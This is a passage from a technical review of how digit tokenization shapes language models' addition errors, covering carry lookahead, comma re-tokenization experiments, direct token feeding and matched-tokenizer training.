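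This test could easily have missed a small effect. GPT-3.5 got 98% of the sums right when the numbers were written with commas. If each carry had added equally to the risk of error, a sum with two carries would have failed about 1% of the time and one with six carries about 3%. In groups of this size, that is a difference of a few errors.

With commas, 24 of the 25 wrong answers were off by one, always in the last digit of a token. Without commas, 53 of the 56 wrong answers to length-match sums were off by one, 51 of them in the last digit of a token. The answers had seven to nine digits in three tokens, so if these errors had been spread evenly across digits, only about three in eight would have been in a token's last digit.

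A carry from the next token arrives at a token's last digit. In 4,302,080 + 3,529,456, the middle token of the answer is 302 + 529 = 831, with no carry because 080 + 456 is less than 1,000. A model that writes 832 has added 302 and 529 correctly but misjudged the carry. Singh and Strouse infer, from what they call preliminary evidence, that off-by-one errors are more likely between tokens than inside them. They add that three-digit tokens may help with long numbers, because a carry then crosses a token boundary only at every third digit.

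Someone who looked only at the digits would think GPT-3.5 has trouble with carries into the thousands and millions when numbers are written with commas. Without commas, the place values where carries seem to fail would change with the length of the answer, as the place value of the wrong fourth digit does.

### The one-digit lookahead rule

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models writing one digit at a time make carry errors because they start with the leading digit and, for each digit, account for only the column immediately to its right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units sum to 12 and carry 1, which raises the tens from 9 to 10, so the tens carry 1 to the hundreds. To write the 4 correctly, a model has to account for both the tens and the units.

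They state the rule for any number of operands, k. The largest carry that can enter a column is m = ⌊9k/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If t is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, the model picks its carry at random from two values:

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋.

It then adds this carry to its own column's digits and writes the last digit of the result.

With two operands, m is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens sum to 13, so the carry must be 1 and the model correctly starts with 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the model starts with 3 or 4 with equal probability. Only a column sum of 9 leaves the carry uncertain.

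From this, Baeumel and colleagues predict that a model will get the hundreds digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18. The rule is certain for 18 of them and a coin toss for a sum of 9, which gives 18.5/19. But the sums are not equally likely, since 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9 and only one sums to 0. With random digits, the rule is a coin toss 10% of the time, so its expected accuracy is 95%.

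The correction affects how well the rule fits. Without a solved example in the prompt, Gemma-7B got 97.1% of the hundreds digits right and Mistral-7B got 94.6%. With one, they got 98.0% and 97.5%. The paper describes these results as matching 97.4% almost exactly. Only Mistral-7B's result without an example is close to the corrected figure of 95%, and the other three are higher than the rule allows.

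The same correction applies to longer lists of numbers. For k operands, up to ten, the chance that the carry is in doubt is (k − 1)/10, so the predicted accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20. For four operands that is 85%, compared with 87.8% in the paper. Without an example, Mistral got 79% of the hundreds digits right in sums of four numbers, and Gemma got 83%. But the models fell behind the prediction with eight or more operands, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect this is because such sums are rare in training.

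A model adding several operands could do better than chance without looking any further ahead. If the tens digits of four numbers sum to 7, the tens carry to the hundreds only when the units carry 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that always chose the likelier carry would be wrong only in those cases.

### Five carry patterns

Total accuracy is a weak test of the rule, so Baeumel and colleagues also wrote 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. A later version of *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann) repeats the test with two Gemma 2 models in place of Gemma-7B. The table gives the percentage of hundreds digits each model got right.

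| Pattern | Example | Tens digits sum to | Carry under the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | less than 9 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Units carry, tens do not | 236 + 125 = 361 | less than 9 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Units carry through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 0 or 1 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
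| Tens carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | more than 9 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| No carry, tens sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 0 or 1 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

The four models with single-digit tokens fail almost only where the tens digits sum to 9. This is strong evidence that a column sum of 9 is what makes an addition hard for them. The number of carries is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even for a model with single-digit tokens. The rule determines every carry in 888888 + 888888, which has six carries, but leaves the carry uncertain at almost every digit of 444444 + 555555, which has none. So a flat plot of accuracy against carries, like the one for GPT-3.5, is no evidence that tokenization is responsible.

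The models did better than chance, though. If a model only guessed whether to carry, its scores in the two doubtful rows would add up to 100, because any bias towards carrying would raise one score by as much as it lowered the other. Mistral's scores add up to 148 and Gemma-2-9B's to 174. According to the later version of the paper, Gemma-2-9B tends to carry when unsure. That explains why one of its scores is higher than the other, but not why both are high, so these models must get some information from the units column.

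The later version also reports that when a model started 246 + 155 with a 3, it tended to write 391 rather than 301, which Baeumel and colleagues interpret as staying close to the correct 401. But a pupil who forgets to carry from the units would also write 391, so this error fits column addition equally well. The other doubtful pattern distinguishes the two explanations. When a model started 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tended to write 400, whereas a pupil who wrongly carried a 1 from the units would write 408.

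To look for the missing information inside the models, Baeumel and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one digit of the answer from a model's internal values. They trained the probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on 500, using the values from just before the model wrote its first digit. In Gemma and Mistral, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time in every layer, compared with 10% by chance.

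However, a model can write the hundreds digit without computing the units digit, as long as it computes whether the units column carries. The probes did not test for that carry, so their low score is compatible with the better-than-chance results in the table.

The later version adds an intervention in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers ran 347 + 231 = 578 but set the neurons associated with the tens digit to the activity they had during 347 + 482 = 829. The probability that the model would write 5 for the hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The model evidently uses the tens column to decide the carry, but the experiment does not rule out a weaker influence from the units.

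### Llama 3 and three-digit tokens

Llama 3 made none of these errors because it writes 401 as one token and must compute every carry in one step. The probes found all three digits of the answer in its internal values before it wrote anything. An observer who compared it with Mistral on three-digit sums might conclude that it had learned a better algorithm. In their work on output supervision, Baeumel and colleagues found that, of the numeric reasoning papers they reviewed, fewer than 10% report how many digits a token holds and 69% compare models with different tokenization schemes without noting the difference.

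To test the lookahead rule on Llama 3, *The Lookahead Limitation* uses six-digit operands, which Llama 3 splits into two tokens of three digits. The model then has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. Under the rule, it takes the hundreds column into account when it writes the first token, but not the tens or the units. The paper tests 100 sums of each of three kinds:

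- 111234 + 111514 = 222748, where no column carries or sums to 9
- 111721 + 111435 = 223156, where the hundreds column carries into the thousands
- 111382 + 111634 = 223016, where the hundreds digits sum to 9 and a carry from the tens passes through them

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for the third kind of sum. Llama 3 70B got that digit right in 79% of sums of the first kind, 67% of the second and 48% of the third. A model that added the whole second chunk before writing the first would handle the third kind easily, because 382 + 634 is 1016, which produces a carry. Llama 3's results on three-digit sums show that it can add such chunks, but it apparently does not use the full result for the carry.

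This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the single-digit models. The larger Llama got the first digit of the answer wrong in 30% of the sums with no carry, so it often failed for some other reason. There is also no set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and nothing carries. Without such a set, we can't distinguish a model that is uncertain about the carry from one that never passes a carry through a 9.

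### How often a short lookahead fails

The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how many carries the model has to anticipate, and so on the tokenizer. With single-digit tokens, a one-digit lookahead leaves the carry uncertain whenever the next column sums to 9, which happens 10% of the time. With three-digit chunks grouped from the right, the same lookahead leaves it uncertain whenever the hundreds column of the next chunk sums to 9. This also happens 10% of the time, but there are only a third as many boundaries. A lookahead covering the whole next chunk would leave the carry uncertain only when the two chunks sum to exactly 999, which is true of one pair in a thousand.

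The table applies this to a sum of two random nine-digit numbers, for a model that guesses with a 50% chance of being right whenever the lookahead doesn't determine the carry, and makes no other mistakes. If the lookahead covers the last column or chunk completely, it always determines the carry out of it, because nothing carries into it.

| Tokens | Lookahead | Carries that can be in doubt | Chance of doubt at each | Sums right |
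|---|---|---|---|---|
| single digits | one digit | 8 | 10% | 66% |
| threes from the right | one digit | 3 | 10% | 86% |
| threes from the right | whole chunk | 2 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The first two models use the same lookahead and differ by 20 percentage points only because they have different numbers of chunk boundaries. An observer could wrongly conclude that one has a better algorithm.

GPT-3.5's results with commas fall between these cases. Its 1,300 sums had 2,600 token boundaries. A one-digit lookahead would have left the carry undetermined at about 260 of them and gotten it wrong at about 130. A two-digit lookahead, which leaves the carry undetermined 1% of the time, would have produced about 13 errors, and a whole-chunk lookahead less than one. The model made at most 24 such errors, so it must have used more than the first digit of the next chunk, but it did not reliably use the whole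 chunk. The 51 errors on sums without commas are also fewer than the 85 or so that the one-digit rule predicts. Singh and Strouse did not report which digits followed the errors, which would be a more direct test than the totals.

### Close carries in long sums

Bie and colleagues tested newer models on sums of up to 100 digits and defined carry errors without assuming any particular lookahead. They looked at the leftmost wrong digit in each wrong answer. They counted the answer as a close-carry error if that digit was one too high and the column to its right (including any incoming carry) summed to 9, or if the digit was one too low and that column summed to 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, for example, the units sum to 10, so any answer from 20 to 29 counts.

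These two combinations were much more common than any other pairing of a digit error with a column sum. However, the mix of errors did not follow token length. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both have tokens of up to three digits, but close carries dominated for Claude Opus 4.1 and misalignments dominated for GPT-5.

Every error that the one-digit lookahead rule predicts counts as a close carry, but the rule does not predict errors in all close carries. About 19% of the columns in a long random sum are close carries. In slightly more than half of these, the digits themselves sum to 9, and the rule cannot determine whether the column carries. In the rest, the digits sum to 8 with an incoming carry or to 10 without one, and the rule predicts no errors. Bie and colleagues pooled both kinds, so their totals do not show whether the models fail because of a short lookahead.

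Bie and colleagues also asked whether one close-carry error makes another more likely. In their simplest model, each close carry fails independently with probability p, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, the language model would get 74% of sums with 15 close carries right, and 55% of those with 30.

To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and kept only those that a model had answered correctly or with a close-carry error. They set p to match the model's error rate on these sums. If failures are independent, the probability of getting exactly i close carries correct before the first failure should be p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed distributions were often close to this, especially Gemma 3 27B's. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which Bie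 and colleagues connect with a general rise in accuracy towards the end of the answer. The lookahead rule predicts a small effect of this kind, because the last close carry is sometimes in the units column, which receives no carry.

A good fit to the formula doesn't rule out errors that closely follow token boundaries. Suppose a model with three-digit tokens fails only on carries that cross a token boundary, and fails on 6% of the close ones. About a third of close carries cross a boundary, so the model fails on 2% of close carries on average. The number of successes before its first failure then follows nearly the same curve as for a model that fails on 2% of close carries everywhere. To find out whether Claude's or GPT-4o's errors follow token boundaries, one would have to sort their first wrong digits by position in the output token, as Singh and Strouse did for GPT-3.5.

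### A carry estimated with noise

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation of off-by-one errors, in which the model looks at all the lower columns but not precisely enough. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated what they call the carry potential,

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …,

where t₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, t₂ that of the column after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the exact carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds. The noise matters only when Φ is close to a whole number, and it makes the digit one too high or one too low. The errors they observed did cluster near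 whole numbers.

This explains why the single-digit models did better than a coin toss when the tens summed to 9. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, Φ is 1.02, and for 256 + 142 it is 0.98. The units affect Φ slightly, so a model with moderate noise would be right more often than not. Noise should also cause errors when the tens sum to exactly 10 and the units sum to very little, since Φ is then just above 1, but the one-digit rule predicts no errors there. Mistral got all 100 sums in the "tens carry" row right, including about 20 whose tens summed to 10 if the digits were random. This is slight evidence for the one-digit rule.

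The six-digit sums do not distinguish between the two explanations. In 111382 + 111634, the second chunks sum to 1,016, so Φ for the thousands column is 1.016, and a noisy estimate could easily fall below 1. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.012 would also produce the 24 boundary errors that GPT-3.5 made with commas. But the noise level is adjustable, so matching the total is easy. A better test would be to check whether the errors occurred where neighbouring chunks summed to close to 1,000.

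The noise explanation has done poorly outside addition. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When they fitted the noise model to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit by two-digit problems, it predicted them worse than a constant error rate would have. In the tens column, 92.7% of that model's wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A carry that is off by one changes the digit's parity, so most of these errors cannot be off-by-one carries. Off-by-one errors dominated only in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, at 64% and 85% of errors.

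Tokenization does not easily explain this pattern. Two other Qwen models showed a milder version of it, but Gemma 4 E2B, which also splits numbers into single digits, did not. Llama 3.2 3B did not show it either, even when Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that each had its own token. But Gemma and Llama got fewer than 30% of the problems right, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that their many other errors may have hidden the effect.

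### Which carry errors depend on the tokenizer

Close-carry errors occur in addition with both single-digit and three-digit tokens, so chunking does not create them. The sensitivity to a column sum of 9 is clearest in Mistral and Gemma, which use single-digit tokens, and Llama 3's results suggest that it persists at the boundary between two chunks. Carry failures near a 9 are therefore evidence about a model's computation, but they alone do not show whether the model ignores the lower digits or estimates their effect imprecisely.

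The tokenizer mainly affects where these errors appear. With single-digit tokens they can occur in nearly every column, whereas with three-digit tokens they seem to affect carries between tokens but not those inside them. The tokenizer also affects how many errors appear, because a model with the same weakness has fewer chances to make a mistake when a sum has fewer token boundaries. So if Llama 3 gets every three-digit sum right and Mistral does not, that is weak evidence about which has the longer lookahead.

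## Re-tokenizing the input of a fixed model

Mistral and Llama 3 differ in size, training data and much else besides their tokenizers, so comparing their errors cannot isolate the effect of tokenization. In a re-tokenization test, the experimenter gives one trained model the same sums twice, splits the digits differently each time, and compares the errors. Because the sums and the model's weights stay the same, any systematic difference in the errors must come from how the digits were split.

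### Moving the boundaries with commas

Singh and Strouse could send OpenAI's models only text, so they changed how the tokenizer split numbers by adding commas. The vocabulary has no token that combines digits with a comma, so every comma forces a break. The tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830|208|0 but 8,302,080 into 8|,|302|,|080, which groups the digits from the right.

The test had four steps:

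1. They used their first set of 90 sums, with operands of seven to nine digits.
2. Before each problem they placed one, two, four or eight solved examples, with operands of the same lengths in the same format.
3. They had the model write its most probable token at every step, so that chance played almost no part in the answer.
4. They ran the problems once with plain numbers and once with commas in both the questions and the example answers, and compared the accuracy.

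With eight examples, writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% (68 to 88 correct answers) and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9% (76 to 89). With one example, GPT-3.5 got 68.5% of the sums right without commas and 95.6% with them. The extra examples helped more when the numbers had no commas, so Singh and Strouse used eight in their other experiments to give that format the best chance.

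Grouping from the right suits addition because each token then acts as a single digit in base 1000. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) formalizes this and gives the example 44505 + 9416 = 53921. Grouped from the right, it becomes 44|505 + 9|416 = 53|921, a sum with two columns. Grouped from the left, it becomes 445|05 + 941|6 = 539|21. Here 445 stands for 44,500 and 941 for 9,410, so the tokens don't form columns in any base.

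### Controls for the other effects of commas

Commas change the chunks, but they also add tokens and are familiar from ordinary text. Singh and Strouse therefore ran further versions of the test on GPT-3.5, each to check a rival explanation.

| Version | What the model sees or writes | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other separators, from the right | 8#302#080+3#529#456= | commas are familiar | about as accurate as with commas |
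| Commas, from the left | 830,208,0+352,945,6= | extra tokens allow extra computation | no recovery, and often worse than plain numbers |
| One or two spaces around + and = | 8302080 + 3529456 = | extra tokens allow extra computation | no recovery |
| Plain question, answer with commas | 8302080+3529456= and then 11,831,536 | only the answer's format matters | well short of the gain from restating |
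| Plain question, restated with commas and then answered | 8,302,080+3,529,456=11,831,536 | the model cannot convert between groupings | nearly as accurate as with commas in the question |

The separators in the first row were a space, a period, a dollar sign and a hash. Few texts contain numbers written like 8#302#080, so the gain cannot depend on the model having been trained on numbers in that form.

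The next two rows concern a rival explanation, that commas help by adding tokens. A model runs once for each token it writes, so it gets five runs to write 11,831,536 and three to write 11831536. It might use the runs spent on commas to work out the next chunk. Commas also lengthen the prompt. A prompt with eight solved examples contains 26 numbers, and adding two commas to each raises its length from 195 tokens to 247. Commas placed from the left add the same number of tokens, and two spaces around each sign bring the total to 240, but neither change helped.

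Singh and Strouse consider this rival explanation effectively ruled out, but each control has a weakness, so I consider it unlikely but not excluded. Numbers such as 830,208,0 are so unusual that GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" them by adding zeros at the end, which would lower its accuracy regardless of any effect from the extra tokens. The spaces are more natural, but they all come before the answer, so the model gets no extra forward passes between chunks of the answer. No control combined a familiar format with extra tokens inside a plain answer.

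The last two rows separate the effect of the answer's chunks from that of the operands' chunks. Adding commas to the answer alone leaves the model with 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, so it has to extract 8 and 3 from the first chunks to write 11. It did much better when it first copied the whole problem with commas, because it could then add tokens that already covered the same decimal places. Singh and Strouse recommend this to users who cannot change the tokenizer.

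They also tried the reverse, with commas in the question and a plain answer. Accuracy fell as they added examples, though examples usually raise it. After one example, GPT-3.5 gave a plain answer only 13.3% of the time and otherwise kept the commas. After eight, it gave a plain answer 98.9% of the time but was less accurate. The gain from commas therefore seems to require the same digit grouping in the operands and the answer.

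### Later models

Singh and Strouse repeated the comma test on five other OpenAI models. Commas made as much difference to the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 as to the March version. The effect was large in the March 2023 version of GPT-4, much smaller in the June version, and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo that November. GPT-4's presumed size, to which Singh and Strouse attribute its smaller losses, does not explain the change between March and June unless OpenAI switched to a larger model under the same name.

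A commercial model is also less fixed than the test assumes. Singh and Strouse noticed that a dated version could give different answers to the same prompt even with randomness turned off. They also lost access to the March version of GPT-4 before its announced retirement date. Anyone repeating the test on such a model should run both formats on the same day with the same problems.

Buckley also ran his July 2024 test of 300 sums with commas in the numbers, giving models from four companies eight solved examples. He later used longer numbers for three of them. The last column of the table is calculated from his accuracies.

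| Model | Operand digits | Plain | With commas | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 7–9 | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7–9 | 50.3% | 97.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7–9 | 68.0% | 98.0% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 7–9 | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7–9 | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 7–9 | 94.0% | 98.3% | 72% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18–20 | 0.3% | 72.7% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18–20 | 35.3% | 85.0% | 77% |
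| GPT-4o | 18–20 | 89.7% | 96.3% | 64% |

Commas removed about 13 of GPT-4o's roughly 18 errors on the shorter sums and nearly two thirds of its errors on the longer ones. The gain on the shorter sums was only 4.3 percentage points because GPT-4o made few errors to begin with. It made far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 in this test, but most of them still depended on how the numbers were written.

The gains do not all have the same cause. Claude 2.1 used pure BPE, so commas both grouped its digits from the right and removed most of the irregularity in its splits. Its very large gain reflects both changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain from 92% to 100% is harder to interpret because how its tokenizer splits digits is uncertain. If it already gave each digit its own token, as Gemini 2.5 appears to, then commas left its digit tokens unchanged and the gain has some other cause.

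Buckley also tested two newer Claude models on plain numbers. Claude 3 Haiku got 99% of the shorter sums right and 94.3% of the longer ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all of them right. He attributes these scores to the right-to-left grouping he had inferred for Claude 3. That may be correct, but Anthropic changed more than the tokenizer between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Mistral and Llama.

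### Separators have effects of their own

Models that give each digit its own token are a control for the comma test. For these models, a comma adds a token but does not change how the digits are grouped. If their accuracy changes with commas, digit grouping cannot be the cause.

*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, each written in plain form and in six regional formats. The operands had up to eight digits, and some were decimals. Some of the large models did at least as well with American commas as with plain numbers, which agrees with Singh and Strouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on formatted numbers.

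Reddy and colleagues link Gemini's weakness to its single-digit tokens. But Gemini splits the digits the same way with or without separators, so those tokens alone cannot explain why formatting would hurt it. Two small models with single-digit tokens, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, also did best with the American format and worst with the one that swaps the comma and the period. The separators evidently affect accuracy even when they don't change how the digits are split.

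Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much each format changes the odds of a correct answer, pooling results over models and prompts. The table converts some of these estimates into accuracy for a hypothetical model that gets 90% of answers right in the American format.

| Format | Example | Digit chunks in GPT-4o | Odds relative to American format | Accuracy, if American is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
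| American | 922,436.38 | 922, 436, 38 | 1 | 90% |
| Thin space instead of comma | 922 436.38 | 922, 436, 38 | 0.37 | 77% |
| Indian | 9,22,436.38 | 9, 22, 436, 38 | 0.26 | 70% |
| Comma and period swapped | 922.436,38 | 922, 436, 38 | 0.10 | 48% |

Replacing the comma with a thin space lowers GPT-4o's accuracy nearly as much as Indian digit grouping does, even though only the Indian grouping changes the digit chunks. Swapping the comma and period lowers accuracy the most, also without changing the chunks. Reddy and colleagues found that much of the training text that groups digits with periods consists of things like IP addresses, which involve no arithmetic.

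This seems to contradict Singh and Strouse's finding that a hash worked about as well as a comma. Worked examples probably account for much of the difference. Singh and Strouse showed eight before every sum, whereas most of Reddy and colleagues' prompts had none. When Reddy and colleagues added two, performance improved by 20 to 60%. Their problems also included decimals, in which a period or comma may either separate groups of digits or mark the decimal point. A re-tokenization test with separators should therefore include examples in the same format. Otherwise, errors caused by unfamiliar notation could hide the benefit of better token boundaries or be mistaken for errors caused by worse ones.

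Even with examples, a separator is an extra token that may help the model track its position in the number. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that commas do not indicate a group's magnitude, so a model still has to work out from the group's position whether 123 means 123 or 123,000. But commas mark where each group begins, which could make counting groups easier. Testing the effect of token boundaries alone requires changing how the text is split without changing the text.

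### Feeding chosen tokens to an open model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can bypass its tokenizer and input token IDs they choose themselves. Llama 3.1's vocabulary already contains 8, 302 and 080, so an experimenter can split 8302080 as 8|302|080 instead of the tokenizer's 830|208|0, which also has three tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Accuracy was 36.5% when the numbers were split into chunks from the left, as is standard, and 70.2% when they were split from the right, even though the model had not trained on plain numbers split that way. Neither extra tokens nor commas can explain the gain.

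Part of the gain may come from answers that differ in length from the operands. If the operands were random and half the problems were additions, about 60% of the additions would have an eleven-digit answer and about 21% of the subtractions an answer shorter than ten digits. These would make up about 41% of the problems, enough to account for the whole gain of 33.7 points. But Llama 3.1 8B got 63.5% of the problems wrong with standard chunks, so it must also have failed on many answers of the same length as the operands. GPT-3.5 got 94% of such sums right, though with shorter numbers.

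The direction of the answer's chunks is also puzzling. Zheng and colleagues found that models generally reply in standard tokens however the input is split. For example, they would supply 8492079913 + 4877278482 as 8|492|079|913 and 4|877|278|482. The answer in standard tokens is 133|693|583|95, so its boundaries do not match those of the operands. This mismatch reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy when Singh and Strouse gave it questions with commas and asked for answers without them. Perhaps Llama regroups digits better when the operands are chunked from the right, or perhaps it wrote these answers with commas or in nonstandard tokens. Recording the output tokens would distinguish these explanations.

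In an open model, an experimenter can also control the answer's tokens by blocking all others. Ayoobi and colleagues did something similar in their word-replacement test. They blocked the tokens that let a model write the old word with a different split, and the models then often managed the task. For sums, an experimenter could use this method to test all four combinations of left and right grouping for operands and answers, without separators or format instructions.

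### Unfamiliar splits

A split that the tokenizer never produces can also cause errors. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues tried random splits and single-character splits on 20 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to arithmetic. With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Single-character splits lowered the score further in all three models.

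On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, random splits lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for Qwen, 11.7 for Llama and 23.1 for OLMo. These results show why a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5 has only single-digit number tokens, so the random splits could not change its numbers, and its whole drop must come from splitting the words around them. Llama's drop could come from the words, the numbers or both.

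A gain in accuracy after re-tokenizing is better evidence than a loss. If a model improves on a split it has never seen, the new boundaries helped more than their unfamiliarity hurt. A loss may be due to the unfamiliarity alone, so it is little evidence about how the model adds.

The effect of re-tokenizing also depends on the model's training. Zheng and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to answer requests. When a question was split into single characters, the base models' replies were nearly gibberish. At most 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Most of the problem disappeared after the first stage of training on requests and replies. The researchers think base models treat the odd splits as misspellings and try to continue in the same style.

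Their tests with Llama 3.1 8B support this. Both versions could repeat an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one oddly split and one with a real error, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance. Readers can often ignore a misspelling, but a wrong digit makes a different number. Before running the sums, it is worth asking the model to copy a re-split number in ordinary form. If it cannot, a wrong sum may be a reading error.

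Direct feeding cannot re-split numbers for Gemma, Qwen and other models that have only single-digit number tokens. The only re-tokenization test left for these models is inserting separators, which adds tokens without regrouping the digits.

### Subtraction, multiplication and division

Most of the evidence concerns addition. Zheng and colleagues give one score for addition and subtraction together, so the gain may be larger for one than for the other. Reddy and colleagues tested all four operations and found multiplication by far the hardest. But they estimated a single effect for each format across all operations, so their estimates don't show whether commas help multiplication as much as addition.

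Grouping digits from the right should make at least part of a multiplication easier, because the last token of the answer then depends only on the last token of each operand. In 8302080 × 3529456, those tokens are 080 and 456, and their product, 36,480, gives the answer's last three digits, 480. Grouping from the left makes the last tokens 0 and 6, which determine only the final digit. With either grouping, the middle chunks of the product depend on several pairs of operand chunks, so a model could still fail there for reasons that have little to do with the chunk boundaries.

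### Interpreting the outcome

Comparing total accuracy shows whether the split matters, but learning about the procedure requires comparing the errors, including their positions and wrong values. With plain numbers, GPT-3.5 got the fourth digit wrong when the answer was longer than both operands, and this error disappeared with commas. Its off-by-one errors fell almost entirely on the last digit of a token in both formats, so they moved when commas changed where the tokens ended. In a seven-digit answer such as 7831536, the first two tokens end at the ten-thousands and tens digits without commas, and at the millions and thousands digits with them.

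The test also lets an experimenter predict an error in advance. Bie and colleagues linked the three-place shifts of GPT-4o and Claude to their three-digit tokens without re-splitting the input. Suppose an open model with three-digit tokens makes the same mistake on 402315386 + 351264108 and answers 402666650108. An experimenter could supply the operands in pairs of digits, as 40|23|15|38|6 and 35|12|64|10|8. If the model misaligns the operands by one token, the shift should now be two places and the answer should begin 405828. If the answer still begins 402666, the model shifts by three places regardless of how many digits its tokens hold, perhaps because it learned to handle numbers in groups of three digits.

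If an error stays at the same decimal place when the input is split differently, that would be evidence against token boundaries as its cause. Adder D, which loses only the carry from the hundreds to the thousands, would make the same mistakes under every split. A real model could also behave like this if it converted its tokens to digits before adding, and it may have learned to do so because of its tokenizer. Re-tokenizing the input of a trained model cannot test that, because it doesn't change how the model was trained.

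| What happens to the error pattern | Example | What one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It vanishes | GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digit, with commas | The pattern depends on the split, and the model can add these numbers when the split suits it | Whether the boundaries or the separators helped, and whether the model uses the same procedure in both cases |
| It moves with the boundaries | GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors, which stay at the ends of tokens | The weak step lies between chunks, not at a fixed decimal place | Why that step fails, for example through a short lookahead or a noisy estimate of the carry |
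| It stays at the same decimal places or column sums | Adder D | The boundaries in the input do not cause the errors | Whether the model converts chunks to digits first, and whether its tokenizer shaped the procedure in training |
| Errors increase everywhere | Many benchmark scores under random splits | The model handles the new split badly | What caused the original pattern |

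## Training matched models with different tokenizers

Researchers train several models from scratch with the same design and data mix but different tokenizers, then compare their performance to find out whether the tokenizer affects which procedure a model learns.

### Equal tokens, equal text and equal size

Changing the tokenizer also affects how much text a model reads during training and how many parameters (adjustable values) it has.

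In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, which they took from existing models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for the model whose tokenizer makes every byte a token, and 471 gigabytes, nearly five times as much, for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues considered it worse to give every model the same text, because some models would then train for many more steps than others, and the length of training strongly affects performance. To check this choice, they also trained four models on equal amounts of text. The 25 tokenizer comparisons in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* have the same limitation, because they also fix the number of tokens and let the amount of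 text vary.

The sum 402315386+351264108=753579494 takes 29 tokens if each digit is a token and 11 if digits are grouped in threes, so a model with three-digit tokens sees about 2.6 times as many such sums in the same number of training tokens. If it adds better than a single-digit model, the extra examples may be the reason. A better result from the single-digit model is more convincing evidence that the tokenizer matters, because that model saw fewer sums.

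A larger vocabulary also requires a larger embedding table. In a model that stores 2,048 values per token, every 50,000 extra tokens add about 100 million parameters. Number tokens add little, since all 1,110 strings of up to three digits need only about two million parameters. But researchers who reuse whole tokenizers from existing models also bring in different word vocabularies, which can change the parameter count much more.

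Hugging Face gave its models with larger vocabularies fewer layers, the successive stages of computation in a transformer, so that all the models had about 1.45 billion parameters. Parameters in layers and in the embedding table are not interchangeable, though, because a model uses every layer for every token but uses each row of the embedding table only when the corresponding token appears.

### Single digits against longer tokens

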